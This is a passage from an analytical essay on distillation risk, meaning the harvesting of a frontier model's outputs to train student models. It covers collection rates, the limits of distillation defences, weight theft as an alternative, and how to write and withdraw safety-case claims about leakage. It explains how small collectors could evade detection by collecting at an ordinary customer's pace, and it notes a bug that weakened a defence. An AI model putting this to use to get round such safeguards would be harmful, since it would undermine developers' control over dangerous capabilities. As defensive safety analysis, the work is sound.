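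In the other incident, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. At 360 requests a day, they could have collected 5,000 exchanges in that time. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody has presented evidence that the contractors trained a model, though thezvi considers distillation the most worrying possible use of the access. Anthropic says it has observed no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, but less can be concluded from that statement because the contractors had access for about two weeks before the company knew.

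### What a 99% cut would leave

A 99% cut, the top of the range Anthropic reported in October, would reduce the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba to 1.51 million, about 300 times the 5,000 behind the main result of the chemistry study. This is an illustration, not an estimate of real leakage, because the reported reduction concerns reasoning tokens, while the chemistry students learned from finished answers, and Alibaba mostly collected material about software. Still, if just one in 300 of the remaining exchanges were a suitable chemistry answer, there would be enough for a training set of about 5,000.

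The effect of such a cut depends on how many exchanges the collector needs. Alibaba averaged about 1.64 million exchanges a day. The table shows how long collections of different sizes would take at that rate and at 1% of it.

| Collection | Exchanges | At the full rate | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set in the chemistry study | 5,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| Anthropic's minimum for a successful attack | 10,000 | 9 minutes | 15 hours |
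| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 2 weeks | 3.8 years |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 3 months | 25 years |

The defence works against a company that needs 151 million exchanges, because the company can't wait 25 years to collect them. It delays someone who needs only 5,000 by less than a day. A small collector wouldn't have Alibaba's thousands of accounts, but could collect at the pace of an ordinary customer and might never trigger the defence.

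The overall percentage also doesn't show what happens to small collectors. Suppose 20 people each collect 5,000 chemistry answers during Alibaba's campaign. If a defence cuts Alibaba's collection by 99% and leaves the 20 people alone, the total falls by 98.9%. If it also stops all 20, the total falls by 99.0%. Both results fall within the published range of 90 to 99%, so that range can't show whether the small collectors were stopped. A cut in industrial collection therefore does not by itself show that narrow, small-scale collection is limited, and a developer would have to measure that separately.

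### Substitutes and the expiry date

Claim 4 lets a developer argue that students could learn the same things elsewhere. The evidence would be a small $A(n)$ for the named capability, using the best available open-weight teacher. The developer would also have to show that the alternative is available at about the same time.

Stealing a model's weights is an alternative to distilling its outputs. According to rud.is, the August report warns that distillation defences and stricter customer checks make theft more attractive by comparison. Anthropic's current security does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. A developer that strengthens its defences against distillation should therefore check whether its claims about theft still hold, because the same buyer may try both.

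The leakage branch can go out of date even if the teacher never changes. Anthropic's August report covers the situation on 15 July, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Once people could download K3, a distiller had a much stronger starting point than the Llama models in the chemistry study, and training on old transcripts might improve K3 more than it improved earlier students. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an extra risk analysis between reports when one of its own models becomes significantly more capable or dangerous. Another company's open-weight release does not trigger this requirement, so a leakage branch would need its own rule for when to update.

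Developers should also test again when they change what the teacher may discuss. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Fable 5.1 will allow some searching for software vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 did. This helps people who defend software, which may well justify the change. But finding a vulnerability is close to exploiting it, so results from students trained on Fable 5's outputs might understate what a student could learn from Fable 5.1.

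A safety case that expired after three to six months would match Anthropic's existing schedule for Risk Reports. A fixed expiry date is useful because the developer may not hear about every better student or training method. When the case expires, the developer would train new students on both old and new outputs. The old outputs still matter after the developer retires the teacher, because collectors may have kept copies.

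### What a developer can claim now

A developer that protects its models as Anthropic does can reasonably claim that its defences make industrial copying slower and more expensive. The drop in harvested reasoning supports this, as do the smaller gains in coding and hacking when Anthropic trained its own student models. The claim should come with a date and a list of models. According to rud.is, the defences in the August report covered only Fable 5 at the time. That probably refers to the paraphrased notes, because Anthropic has summarised Claude's reasoning by default since Opus 4. The report called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them, and a bug weakened the paraphrasing on one service for a few days after Fable 5's launch. A few days make little difference to a three-month campaign, but they are long enough to collect several thousand exchanges.

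No public evidence supports the claim that a model on general sale does not leak any of a named dangerous capability. The best public test found leakage in chemistry, Anthropic's results in biology were mixed, and no developer has published a measured limit on what small collections of outputs can leak. Withholding a model gives a developer a better basis for a strong claim. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic will not release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Outsiders can't buy that model's answers, though Anthropic would still have to account for stolen access and for any public models it trains on those answers.

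A developer could use methods it already knows to support a more limited claim that falls between these. It could claim that students trained on up to, for example, 50,000 well-chosen permitted answers did no better on a named capability than students trained on answers from an open-weight teacher. This claim would not cover 500,000 answers or next year's students, but another laboratory could try to refute it, which is hard to do with a claim that distillation has become more difficult.

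The developer should write down in advance what would make it withdraw the claim. The clearest reason would be that a student model, trained by the developer or an outsider, reaches the capability with fewer exchanges than the branch allows. Other reasons would be that a tester collects more than $U$ without being stopped, that monitoring has a long gap like the one in Anthropic's feedback traffic, or that a public student model has both the capability and a strong watermark from the teacher.

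A developer that withdraws the claim can still keep the teacher model available. It could restrict the most useful answers to vetted users, limit the claim to a shorter period, or accept the remaining risk openly and explain why. It will be tempted to redefine the threshold instead. thezvi expects Anthropic and other leading developers to do this when a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless. An outside reviewer could make that harder by deciding whether a withdrawal condition has been met.

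### Whether the branch is too uncertain to write

A sceptic could say that nearly every quantity here is a guess, because the developer doesn't know who is collecting outputs, which student model they will use or how well its own test tasks represent a real weapon. Writing the guesses down as a structured argument could make them look like knowledge. Feakins and colleagues discuss a similar criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", meaning a document that merely confirms what an organisation had already decided.

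A branch with no tests behind it would deserve that label. But Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout a system's development, so it should lead to the work that Greenblatt wants. To support this branch, the developer would have to train students, test its monitoring and compare its model with open-weight teachers. Without the branch, Anthropic's finding that total collection has fallen could easily be mistaken for evidence about small collectors.

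Rough numbers can also be enough for a decision. Suppose a developer knows only that a student needs between 2,000 and 50,000 exchanges to reach a capability, and it wants that number to be at least four times what people can collect unnoticed. The claim fails across the whole range if people can collect 200,000 exchanges, and holds across the whole range if they can collect no more than 500. If they can collect 5,000, the claim holds only if the student needs at least 20,000, so the developer knows to run an experiment that narrows the range.

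Publishing the branch could show collectors which answers teach a student most and how much they can take before anyone notices. The developer could remove those details from the public version and let outside reviewers check the full argument. Anthropic's policy already allows it to withhold information for public safety if it discloses that it has done so.
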